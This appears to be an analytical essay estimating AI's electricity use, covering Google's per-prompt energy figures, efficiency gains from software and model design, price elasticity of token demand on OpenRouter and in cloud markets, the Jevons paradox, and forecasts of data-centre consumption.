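The best evidence from inside a company is *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It reports a measured median of 0.24 watt-hours of electricity per text prompt in Google's Gemini app in May 2025, about what a human brain uses in 43 seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10, so published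 estimates disagree partly because they include different things.

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt leaves out training, users' own devices and the networks outside its data centres. To find the median, the researchers ranked Google's models by their average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A small number of very long requests could use most of the electricity without changing the median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts wouldn't give total electricity use.

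The median had been 33 times higher a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. One of the model improvements, "mixture of experts", divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Another, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one.

Google may not be able to repeat a gain of that size. It implies a median of about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, more than double the 3 watt-hours that the researcher Alex de Vries had estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023, so Google may have started from an unusually inefficient position. The median also depends on which models people use, so moving most users to a smaller model would lower it even if no individual model improved. Google's hardware improved more slowly. Its data centres delivered over six times as much computing per unit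 of electricity as five years before, or about 43 per cent more each year.

Price data support the same conclusion. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes practically all of the fall in token prices since 2020 to software and model design, and none to cheaper chips. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computing 18-fold. However, Du attributes to software any part of the fall that the other measured costs can't explain, including any caused by companies accepting lower profits, so prices are a poor guide to energy use.

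AI models have begun to make themselves cheaper to run. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote the low-level code that runs it on the chips. Together with other improvements to that code, this cut the cost of serving by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments to improve a small "draft" model, which predicts several tokens ahead so that the large model can check them all at once. The better predictions made generating tokens over 15 per cent more efficient. If the two gains are independent, together they lower the cost by about 30 per cent.

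OpenAI reported costs rather than energy, but producing more tokens from the same chips should use less electricity per token. The following day, it cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The two gains it had quantified could account for less than half of that cut.

Training has become more efficient as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then modelled capability as

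C = k log F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability extra computing buys and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Whatever improvement remained among the leading models they credited to b. On this basis, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

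The estimate is very sensitive to k. One family of Meta's models gave a fourfold annual gain and another gave twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The estimate also covers only training. A method that reduces the computing needed to train a model can leave the computing needed to run it unchanged, or increase it if the model produces long reasoning.

The recent record doesn't support the claim in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that software improvements now "operate within tight bounds". Overheads such as cooling are close to their minimum, since in Google's data centres they add only 9 per cent to the electricity the computers use. But nobody knows how little computing is needed to answer a question well, and models that search for savings could find more.

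### Floors set by mathematics

Mathematicians can prove how much computing some tasks require. Most of the computing in AI models is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method uses n³ multiplications to multiply two matrices that each have n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

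In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication could fall to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published a proof that the exponent can go no lower. OpenAI also wrote out the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Maier (2026) explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, and Shpilka (2026) describes the faster method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

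The theorem is of little use for estimating how much energy AI needs. For grids with n = 10,000 rows and columns, the textbook method takes 10^12 multiplications, while the proven minimum is half of n^(9/4), or 5 × 10^8, which is 2,000 times below current practice. The exponent also doesn't show engineers how to get near that minimum, because it describes how the work grows for enormous grids and ignores constant factors. A method with a better exponent can easily be slower at practical sizes, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. The minimum also applies only when the computer needs the exact product of two arbitrary grids, whereas a mixture-of-experts model saves energy by skipping most of the multiplications.

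### The Decadal Plan

The best-known warning that efficiency will not keep up with demand came from the chip industry. In its January 2021 *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an American research consortium, said computing might be unable to keep growing by 2040 because it would need more energy than the world was expected to produce. Zhirnov, the consortium's chief scientist, presented the reasoning that April.

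The projection multiplies the number of times that the world's computers switch a bit by the energy of each switch. To get the number of switches, it uses a relationship found in processors built between 1971 and 2019:

instructions = k × (bit switches)^p

where k is a constant and p is about two-thirds. Faster processors needed more switches for each instruction. If the relationship holds for the world as a whole, a thousandfold increase in computing takes about 32,000 times as many switches, and energy use rises far faster than the computing does.

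That step is the weakest part of the argument. The relationship compares different processor designs, but the world also adds computing by buying more copies of the same design. Two identical chips have twice the switches of one and carry out twice the instructions, which makes p equal to one. Designers have also moved much of the work to specialised chips. Zhirnov's slides give about 10^9 instructions per joule for ordinary processors, while the H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an instruction can do more than one such operation, but AI has clearly left the old trend. According to another slide from the same event, specialised chips would push the energy limit further into the future.

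The starting point is also uncertain, because the slides give the energy per switch as 6 × 10^-18 joules in one place and 10^-16 in another. They put computing's total use in 2018 at about 300 TWh. Computing's use would have to grow by 34 per cent a year from then to reach the world's present energy use of 20 TW, or about 175,000 TWh a year, by 2040. Data centres' electricity use has grown by about 13 per cent a year since 2018, based on Masanet's estimate for that year and the IEA's for 2025.

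The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) also asked the American government for an extra $3.4 billion a year for research. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) wanted $750 million of that to go towards a millionfold improvement in computing's energy efficiency, which is about 5,000 times the gain Ho and colleagues expect from CMOS. The funding request doesn't make the report's projection wrong, and the projection was meant to describe what would happen without new technology. But the growth it assumed should not be read as a forecast.

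### When efficiency stalls

The computing that data centres do equals their energy use multiplied by the operations they get from each joule. The IEA's projection of 950 TWh in 2030 implies that their electricity use will grow about 14 per cent a year. The table combines this growth rate with chips that keep improving at the recent rate and with chips that no longer improve. In the last row, data centres' electricity use grows only as fast as world electricity use did in 2025.

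| Growth in electricity use | Improvement in chips | Growth in compute | Compute doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 29% a year | 48% a year | 1.8 years |
| 14% a year | none | 14% a year | 5 years |
| 3% a year | none | 3% a year | 23 years |

Better software could still get more useful work out of each operation after chips stop improving. If software stopped improving too, AI companies could do more only by buying more electricity, and the waste-heat ceiling would become a limit on computing, though a distant one. With chips at the central limit for CMOS, the 1,220 TW that would warm the Earth by 0.7°C could power about 4.6 million times as much computing as H100s could do on the 55 GW that data centres drew in 2025.

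## How much more AI people buy when the price falls

When better software lets data centres produce an answer with a tenth of the computing, they use less electricity unless customers ask for at least ten times as many answers. Whether customers do depends on how much of the saving AI companies pass on in lower prices and how strongly buyers respond. Analysts have a fair idea of how much is passed on but are much less certain about the response. Economists have begun to study sales of tokens, however, and in 2026 AI companies cut some prices sharply enough to provide a rough test.

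### Electricity's share of the cost

Suppose an operator cuts the electricity that each task needs by a small fraction x, and no other cost changes. If electricity makes up a share s of the total cost and the operator passes the saving on, the price falls by sx. With an elasticity of ε, buyers order εsx more tasks. Total electricity use then changes by

εsx − x = (εs − 1)x

so it rises only if ε × s is greater than one. The rebound is simply εs. If electricity is 10 per cent of the cost, the elasticity has to exceed 10 before the gain raises electricity use. If all costs fall together, an elasticity above one is enough.

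Larger efficiency gains require an even stronger response from buyers to keep total electricity use from falling. If electricity makes up 10 per cent of the price of a task, halving the electricity per task lowers the price by 5 per cent. Buyers would have to double their orders in response, which takes an elasticity of about 13.5.

Hull and Sattath find a similar effect when cryptocurrency miners switch to useful computing. If electricity is 80 per cent of the cost of mining but 40 per cent of the cost of useful computing, and the mining reward is small, the switch raises electricity use only if the price elasticity of demand for useful computing is above about two, because more of each dollar goes to chips.

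For AI, electricity's share of the cost is lower than that. The research institute Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with 1 GW of AI servers and put its full annual cost, including a return for investors, at $8.5 million per megawatt. Epoch assumes that the servers draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. A megawatt of servers therefore uses about 7,100 megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $590,000, or 7 per cent of the total. The share drops to 4.5 per cent if the chips last three years and rises to about 8 per cent if they last seven.

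Figures from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, imply that electricity makes up a larger share of the cost. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the company expects a 1 GW site to spend $1.3 billion a year on electricity, while its hardware loses six times that amount in value. Electricity would then be at most 14 per cent of the annual cost, and less after adding staff, maintenance and interest. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein use the same electricity bill in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, at a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is almost exactly what a site drawing a full gigawatt all year would pay. Most of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from assuming a higher electricity price and heavier use of the machines, and a range of 7 to 14 per cent seems reasonable.

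| Electricity's share of cost | Elasticity needed to raise electricity use | Rebound if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14 | 11% |
| 10% | 10 | 15% |
| 14% | 7 | 21% |
| All costs fall together | 1 | 150% |

No estimate of the elasticity for AI is close to seven, so an improvement that saves only electricity, such as better cooling, will almost certainly reduce electricity use. An operator that lowers a building's PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 cuts the electricity per task by 8 per cent. If electricity makes up 7 per cent of the cost of a task, that cost falls by only 0.6 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers order 0.9 per cent more, and total electricity use falls by 7.5 per cent.

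If programmers cut the computing each task needs by the same 8 per cent, the operator also needs fewer chips and less floor space per task, so the price falls by 8 per cent. Buyers then order 14 per cent more tasks, and electricity use rises by 4 per cent. Most of AI's recent efficiency gains have come from software and model design, so the rest of the argument depends on whether elasticity is above or below one.

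The rule about cooling has an exception, because the formula assumes that operators can buy as much electricity as they like at the going price. An operator whose grid connection is already full will probably use the power it saves on cooling to run more chips, so its total electricity use will stay the same.

The low share also means that expensive electricity does little to restrain AI. If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost about 7 per cent more on Epoch's figures, and with an elasticity of one, customers would order 6 or 7 per cent fewer tasks. This could change if chips became much cheaper. If every other cost halved, electricity's share would rise to 13 per cent.

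### The first estimates from token sales

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of AI models and pay by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenRouter's public data on prices and use with customer records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but estimates elasticity from the OpenRouter data alone.

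A simple comparison of prices and sales would mislead, because expensive models tend to be better ones and people buy them for that reason. The economists got around this by looking at open-source models, which any company with enough chips can download and sell. Several companies sell the same model at different prices, and sometimes change those prices, so a customer who moves to the cheaper seller gets the same model. The economists used 32,539 observations, each of them one company's sales of one model on one day, to fit an equation of the form

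log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + speed and other features + fixed effects

Fixed effects are terms that account for whatever stays constant within a group, such as a model's general popularity. Adding more of them changed the estimate a good deal.

| What the comparison allows for | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Changes from day to day | 0.55 |
| Also differences between models | 1.08 |
| Each model's popularity on each day, and each seller's usual share of it | 1.11 |

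Demirer and colleagues prefer the last figure. Its standard error is 0.22, so the data are compatible with an elasticity anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. They still interpret the result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run, because they expect the elasticity to be substantially smaller for the whole market than for one seller.

The reason is that some of the extra sales come from customers switching sellers. For example, suppose ten companies each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. If one cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 111 million, its elasticity is about 1.1. But if 8 million of the extra tokens went to its rivals' customers, only 3 million are new demand. If all ten companies cut their prices by 10 per cent, customers have no reason to switch, so each company sells about 103 million and the market's elasticity is about 0.3. These numbers are invented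 because the study doesn't measure how much of the response was switching.

Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's own software, which favours cheap sellers when customers let it choose. And the customers aren't typical. Many are young companies that build apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of the tokens.

The other bias runs in the opposite direction, because day-to-day price changes can't show what a hospital or an insurer would do after two years of lower prices. A company needs time to find a use for AI, test it, connect it to its records and train staff, and a 10 per cent fall in token prices for one day won't prompt it to start. Demirer and colleagues accept that Jevons effects could appear over longer periods and that the rapid growth in tokens is consistent with them. The market's elasticity could therefore be below one in the short run and above one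 in the long run.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, used another method on weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' posted prices hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked each group's average price. The estimated elasticity was 0.78. But the method requires guessing how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, and assuming less outside use raised the estimate to 1.10.

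These figures, too, are for one product when its rivals' prices stay the same. Lisk's fitted equation implies that if every seller on OpenRouter cut its prices by 1 per cent, total use would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. That number shouldn't be taken as a measurement, because it depends directly on the assumed size of the market, and the method removes week-to-week growth in total use before estimating anything. But it does show that the elasticity for one product can be very different from the elasticity for the whole market.

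### New models that added customers

Some evidence suggests that releasing cheap models can lead to new uses of AI. Demirer and colleagues tracked token use on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several model launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was less capable but fast and inexpensive, and it appears to have added to total use without displacing other models.

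The largest jump followed the August 2025 release of Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model from Elon Musk's company xAI. whoisnnamdi notes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that xAI subsidised it heavily and at times charged nothing, so the jump is weak evidence of what customers would pay for. The timing might also be a coincidence, because a large app could have joined OpenRouter that week for unrelated reasons. Still, it makes sense that low prices would lead people to use AI for work that was not worth doing before, while a better model at the old price mostly replaces the previous one.

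### A thousandfold fall that customers hardly noticed

The price of AI of the same quality has fallen enormously. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell to about a thousandth of its starting level in two years. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six tests, depending on the test and the level of performance. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model did better on a set of PhD-level science questions at 12 cents per million tokens. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch is unsure that they will last. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a common round figure of a tenfold decline a year.

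Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly moved, because they bought better models as old ones became cheap. Throughout 2025 they paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, though *Tokens Aren't Fungible* suggests that the average rose during the year as customers moved to Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

This makes it hard even to define the response to price. In Lisk's data, weekly tokens on OpenRouter rose from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion between August 2025 and February 2026. Almost none of that growth looks like a response to the price customers paid in 2025, which was roughly steady, but all of it could be a response to the price at constant quality, which was collapsing. Token counts also don't capture the extra electricity used per token when customers spend a price cut on a better model that is larger or reasons for longer.

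Spending gives a way to set a rough upper limit. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that companies' spending on AI models through direct connections to their own software rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, a 2.4-fold increase that Demirer and colleagues cite. If prices at constant quality fall tenfold a year, they fall 3.2-fold in six months. Customers were then buying 2.4 × 3.2, or about 7.6 times, as much AI of a given quality. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity was

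ln 7.6 ÷ ln 3.2 ≈ 1.8

But models also became more capable in those months, and more companies learned how to use them. The elasticity was exactly one if these changes would have increased use 2.4-fold at the old prices, and lower if they would have increased it more.

In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Pass (2026) expects demand for AI to have an elasticity above one because lower prices open up new uses, but gives no estimate. This may be right in the long run, but the token data so far can't confirm it or rule it out.

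### What cloud customers did

Companies were renting computing by the hour before they began buying tokens. In *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, Jiang, Lee and Zomaya found that buyers and renters of whole servers barely responded to price, while customers of public clouds responded modestly. They estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013.

The later estimates that Hull and Sattath collected are lower. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) estimated elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, with just one category of large customers slightly above one. Brand and colleagues (2025) found an elasticity of about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between guaranteed machines and cheaper ones that the operator can take back.

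| Market | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Amazon's public cloud, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Groups of virtual machines (Jin, Peng and Wang) | 0.63–0.94 |
| Guaranteed and interruptible machines (Brand and colleagues) | about 0.5 |

The three studies used different data and methods, so comparing them doesn't establish that demand became less elastic as the cloud matured. Part of the early response was also computing that companies moved from their own server rooms to Amazon's buildings, which isn't new demand for computing. Elasticity may still have fallen, because early price cuts led more companies to close their server rooms, and once most had moved, a lower price could only lead them to run more software. That would fit the straight-line demand curve, on which elasticity falls along with the price.

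AI in 2026 is probably more like the cloud of 2013 than the cloud of today, since many companies hardly use it yet. But 1.2 is only just above the threshold, and it includes customers who were moving work from their own servers.

### Ninety per cent off

OpenAI made the steepest recent price cut for a leading company's models in the summer of 2026. It had released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. On 27 July a promotion halved the prices of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter. On 30 July OpenAI cut its list prices. Luna fell by 80 per cent, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and Terra fell by 20 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). With both reductions, Luna cost 90 per cent less on OpenRouter than in early July, and Terra 60 per cent less, until the promotion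 ended on 14 August.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use before and during the promotion.

| Model | Price (before = 1) | Tokens (before = 1) | Spending (before = 1) | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.1 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Terra | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sol | 1 | 1.11 | 1.1 | – |

Each elasticity is the logarithm of the rise in tokens divided by the logarithm of the fall in price. This gives ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10 = 1.14 for Luna and ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.88 for Terra. Sol stayed at full price, so its 11 per cent rise shows roughly how much use would have grown without the discounts. Adjusting for that growth lowers the elasticities to about 1.1 and 1.8. The full discounts applied on only 16 of the 19 days, so the true values are slightly higher.

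Both elasticities are above one, but they cover only two of the hundreds of models on OpenRouter, so they don't establish the Jevons paradox that OpenRouter's title suggests. Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Of that 7.1-point gain, 5.3 points (about three-quarters) came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from other OpenAI models.

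OpenRouter's figures suggest that total use of the marketplace rose by somewhat less than 15 per cent. OpenAI's share of tokens rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, a factor of 1.75, while its volume "nearly doubled". If its volume had exactly doubled, total use would have risen by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.75, or about 15 per cent. The increase is modest, and part of it is ordinary growth, but Terra and Luna made up less than 1 per cent of the market beforehand, so even a strong response from new customers would barely have changed the total. The experiment shows that developers will readily change models to save money, but not what would happen if every model became 90 per cent cheaper.

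Usage after the promotion shows that the calculation is unreliable. When the promotion ended, OpenRouter's prices for Luna and Terra doubled to match OpenAI's new list prices, yet customers used 38 per cent more of the models over the next six days than during the sale. For those days, the same formula gives a negative elasticity, which would mean that higher prices made people buy more. On X, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only about a third of the 100,000 or more customers who used the models during the sale were still using them.

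The discounts may not have raised electricity use. A job may well use less electricity on Luna than on a large model, so switching could have saved energy even as Luna's token use rose 13.8-fold. OpenRouter counts tokens but does not report energy use.

### When the heaviest users spend less

Spending data from American businesses suggest a weaker response. Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards and software, tracks its customers' AI bills. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price these customers paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. In August, the 1 per cent of companies that spend the most cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent. Those companies provide about 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

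The heaviest users may have used more AI even though they spent less on it. From the start of August to early September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell 22 per cent for Anthropic's models and 38 per cent for OpenAI's. If the heaviest users saw price falls in that range while spending 10 per cent less, they bought between 15 and 45 per cent more tokens. That implies an elasticity of about 0.6 to 0.8, and at that level cheaper computing would lower electricity use.

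These data are weak evidence because they come from one payments company and cover only August, when many people are on holiday. Part of the fall in the average price also came from customers choosing cheaper models rather than from price cuts. According to Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, companies now set cheaper models as the default for their staff. The share of tokens from the most capable models fell from 53 to 45 per cent in about a month. In the spring, some employers displayed rankings of which employees used the most tokens, but Amazon and Meta dropped theirs in May. If staff had been using extra tokens to climb these rankings, some of the earlier demand was for tokens that weren't worth their price.

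OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was more optimistic at a conference in September, saying that the company's revenue from businesses had grown by 32 per cent between June and July. Roytburg thinks that much of this growth came from customers who left competitors. Ramp's heaviest spenders may also be a poor guide to new demand, because they had already adopted AI widely, and the case for a high long-run elasticity depends on companies that have yet to start using it.

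If businesses respond to tighter budgets by sending routine work to a small model, the number of tokens they use can keep rising while the electricity needed to process them falls.

### Why elasticity cannot stay above one for ever

Whatever the elasticity is now, arithmetic limits how long it can remain above one. With a constant elasticity of ε, a tenfold fall in price raises use by a factor of 10^ε and spending by a factor of 10^(ε − 1). At 1.2, spending grows by 58 per cent each time the price falls tenfold. If prices fall tenfold every year and AI starts at 1 per cent of world output, it will take up all of it after

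2 ÷ (1.2 − 1) = 10 years

The 2 is there because going from 1 to 100 per cent takes two factors of ten.

| Elasticity | Growth in spending each year | Years from 1% to 100% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12% | 40 |
| 1.1 | 26% | 20 |
| 1.2 | 58% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 216% | 4 |

Economic growth delays this very little. If world output grows by 3 per cent a year, it takes just under eleven years instead of ten. AI might make the economy grow much faster, but at an elasticity of 1.2, world output would have to grow by 58 per cent every year to keep AI's share from rising. People would also still need to pay for food and housing.

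The limit applies only if prices keep falling. If they fell tenfold once more and then stopped, an elasticity of 1.2 would raise spending by 58 per cent in total, which buyers could afford. An elasticity above one can last through a moderate fall in prices or a short period of rapid decline, but not through a decade of tenfold declines unless AI starts from a very small share of the economy.

Long before AI took up all of world output, customers would stop spending more on it as prices fell. If they spent a fixed share of their income on AI, the elasticity would be exactly one, as it seems to have been for artificial light over much of its history. Electricity use would then grow only as fast as incomes, provided all costs kept falling at the same rate. If AI purchases later grew too slowly to offset falling prices, as happened with lighting after the LED, spending and electricity use would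 both fall.

Epoch's cost figures show how much electricity data centres could use on these budgets. A tenfold rise in their electricity use from its 2025 level would cost customers $5.8 trillion a year, about 5 per cent of world output. The earlier estimate of $3.4 trillion assumed a 10 per cent share and slightly cheaper power. If people spent all of world output on AI at today's costs, data centres would draw about 11 TW. Even if chips and buildings were free and all that money went on electricity, they would draw about 160 TW, roughly an eighth of the 1,220 TW at which waste heat would warm the planet by 0.7°C.

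## What data-centre electricity use has done, and what forecasters expect

Growth in data centres' electricity use has sped up, which suggests that demand for computing is not close to saturation. The world's data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, at the end of the nearly flat years that Masanet's team measured, and about 415 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Their use grew by about 12 per cent a year over that period, and by 17 per cent in 2025.

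### The record since 2018

| Year | World (TWh) | United States (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 205 | 76 |
| 2024 | 415 | 192 |
| 2025 | 485 | 234 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 565–611 | 302 |

The world figures for 2018 and 2024 come from different research teams, but differences in method probably account for little of the rise. The IEA estimated in its 2025 report on AI that data-centre electricity use had grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017, which implies about 210 TWh in 2018, close to what Masanet's team found.

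Only forecasts are available for 2026. The research firm Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh, 26 per cent more than in 2025 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). This implies a 2025 figure of about 448 TWh, lower than the IEA's 485 TWh. Applying Gartner's growth rate to the IEA's figure gives 611 TWh for 2026.

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimate that American data centres' electricity use grew by 14 per cent in 2024, and their model gives growth of 22 per cent for 2025 and 29 per cent for 2026. The 2025 figure is partly a projection because their sales data stopped in the third quarter of that year.

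Sales statistics from the US Energy Information Administration allow a rough check on Berkeley Lab's estimates, which imply that data centres' electricity use rose by about 90 TWh between 2018 and 2023. The statistics count most data centres as commercial customers, along with shops and offices. Between 2019 and 2023, commercial electricity use rose by only 14 TWh nationally. It rose by 42 TWh in the ten states where it grew most, including 14 TWh in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and fell by 28 TWh in the other forty. Either other commercial customers cut their use a great deal, which is plausible given LED lighting and emptier offices, or Berkeley Lab's estimates are somewhat high.

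Most of the recent growth comes from AI. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than three times what they used in 2025. That implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025 and, since their use grew by 50 per cent that year, about 100 TWh in 2024. They therefore added about 50 of the 70 TWh that all data centres added in 2025. Electricity use by other data centres grew by about 6 per cent.

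### Google and Ireland

Google's data centres used 14.4 TWh of electricity in 2020 and 30.8 TWh in 2024, and their use rose 27 per cent in 2024, according to the company's environmental reports. The number of tokens its products processed grew far faster, increasing fiftyfold from 9.7 trillion in April 2024 to 480 trillion in April 2025, according to figures Google announced in May 2025.

Over almost the same twelve months, the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold. If energy per token fell by as much across all of Google's products, the electricity Google used to process tokens rose by about half. This is a rough estimate, because prompts vary in length and the median covers only one app. Customers also didn't ask for all of those tokens. In May 2024 Google began putting AI summaries above ordinary search results in the United States, so people making the same searches as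 before were now using AI.

Data centres take a larger known share of electricity in Ireland than in any other country. They used 5 per cent of its metered supply in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Annual growth in their consumption slowed from 31 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024.

When growth slowed, Ireland's grid operator had largely stopped agreeing to new connections around Dublin, so most of the growth had to come from data centres that already had contracts. We can therefore infer little from the Irish figures about how much computing customers wanted, including whether their demand had levelled off.

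### Users, tasks and energy per task

The electricity that AI services use can be split into three factors:

electricity = users × tasks per user × energy per task

AI-focused electricity use rose by half in 2025, while energy per task fell to a tenth of its previous level. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have risen fifteenfold. The major AI companies' users tripled over about a year, so each user would have requested five times as many tasks on average. Most of the figures behind these estimates come from the IEA.

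The mix of tasks did change, however. In an IEA comparison, the AI chips running a medium-sized model used about 0.05 watt-hours to answer a text query and 7.6 watt-hours to answer with reasoning switched on. An agent that made four to six calls to the reasoning model used about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much as the answer without reasoning. The IEA gives the agent figures as orders of magnitude because agents vary so much.

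If an agent task uses a thousand times as much electricity as a simple text query, a small number of agent tasks can use more than all other tasks combined. The table assumes that all tasks in the first year were simple text queries, and that a year later each kind of task needed a tenth as much energy as before. Total electricity use rises by half in every row.

| Share of tasks done by agents in the second year | Growth in tasks | Growth in tasks per user |
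|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.1% | 7.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.4% | 3-fold | none |
| 1% | 1.4-fold | falls by more than half |

If agents went from nothing to 1 per cent of tasks, the number of tasks grew by only about 40 per cent. The electricity statistics are the same whether people made fifteen times as many requests or a few of them began using agents. To know which happened, analysts would need counts of each kind of task, which AI companies don't publish.

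Even the known tasks use little electricity. Replacing every internet search with an AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, and a billion agent tasks a day at 50 watt-hours each would add 18 TWh. Together, these would equal about a seventh of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

Some of the rest goes to training new models. Smith and colleagues estimate that training used about 35 per cent of the power drawn by American AI servers in 2024, and expect that share to fall to 20 per cent by 2030. AI chips also run the systems that generate video and select the posts and advertisements people see.

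An idle AI server still draws about a fifth of its rated power. Companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, and Smith and colleagues assume that those answering requests will be only 20 per cent utilised on average in 2030. If a busy server draws its full rated power, one that is busy a fifth of the time averages 36 per cent of that power, and one that is busy two-fifths of the time averages 52 per cent. Doubling the work done on the existing servers would therefore raise their electricity use by only 44 per cent.

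### Efficiency and growth together

AI became more efficient in 2025 and used more electricity. Many people take this as proof of a Jevons paradox, but it isn't, because greater capability would increase demand for AI even if prices did not fall. The IEA comes close to making the same mistake when it writes that efficiency gains lead to wider use by making AI cheaper and "more capable and accessible", and calls this the Jevons paradox.

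Revenue figures help separate the two. The major AI companies' revenue rose fivefold over about a year. If the number of tasks rose fifteenfold, revenue per task fell by two-thirds, much less than the tenfold fall in energy per task. A threefold price cut could have caused a fifteenfold rise in tasks by itself only if the price elasticity of demand were about 2.5, higher than any estimate from token or cloud sales.

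If the elasticity was 1.1, about what economists found for individual sellers on OpenRouter, the price cut would have raised the number of tasks 3.3-fold. Better models, new users and new products would account for the remaining factor of 4.5. Without them, electricity use would have fallen by two-thirds, because efficiency rose tenfold and the number of tasks would have risen only 3.3-fold. In this example, efficiency saved a great deal of electricity even though total use rose by half that year.

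The inputs are crude because the revenue figure covers a few large companies, while the electricity figure covers all AI-focused data centres, and the fifteenfold rise assumes a constant mix of tasks. Still, on these numbers, the efficiency gain would have raised electricity use only if the elasticity exceeded 2.1, so the 2025 record is poor evidence for the paradox.

### How forecasters get their numbers

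The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and a decade of growth at that rate would produce almost exactly BloombergNEF's figure. That forecast is well above the IEA's 2025 scenarios for 2035, which ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh.

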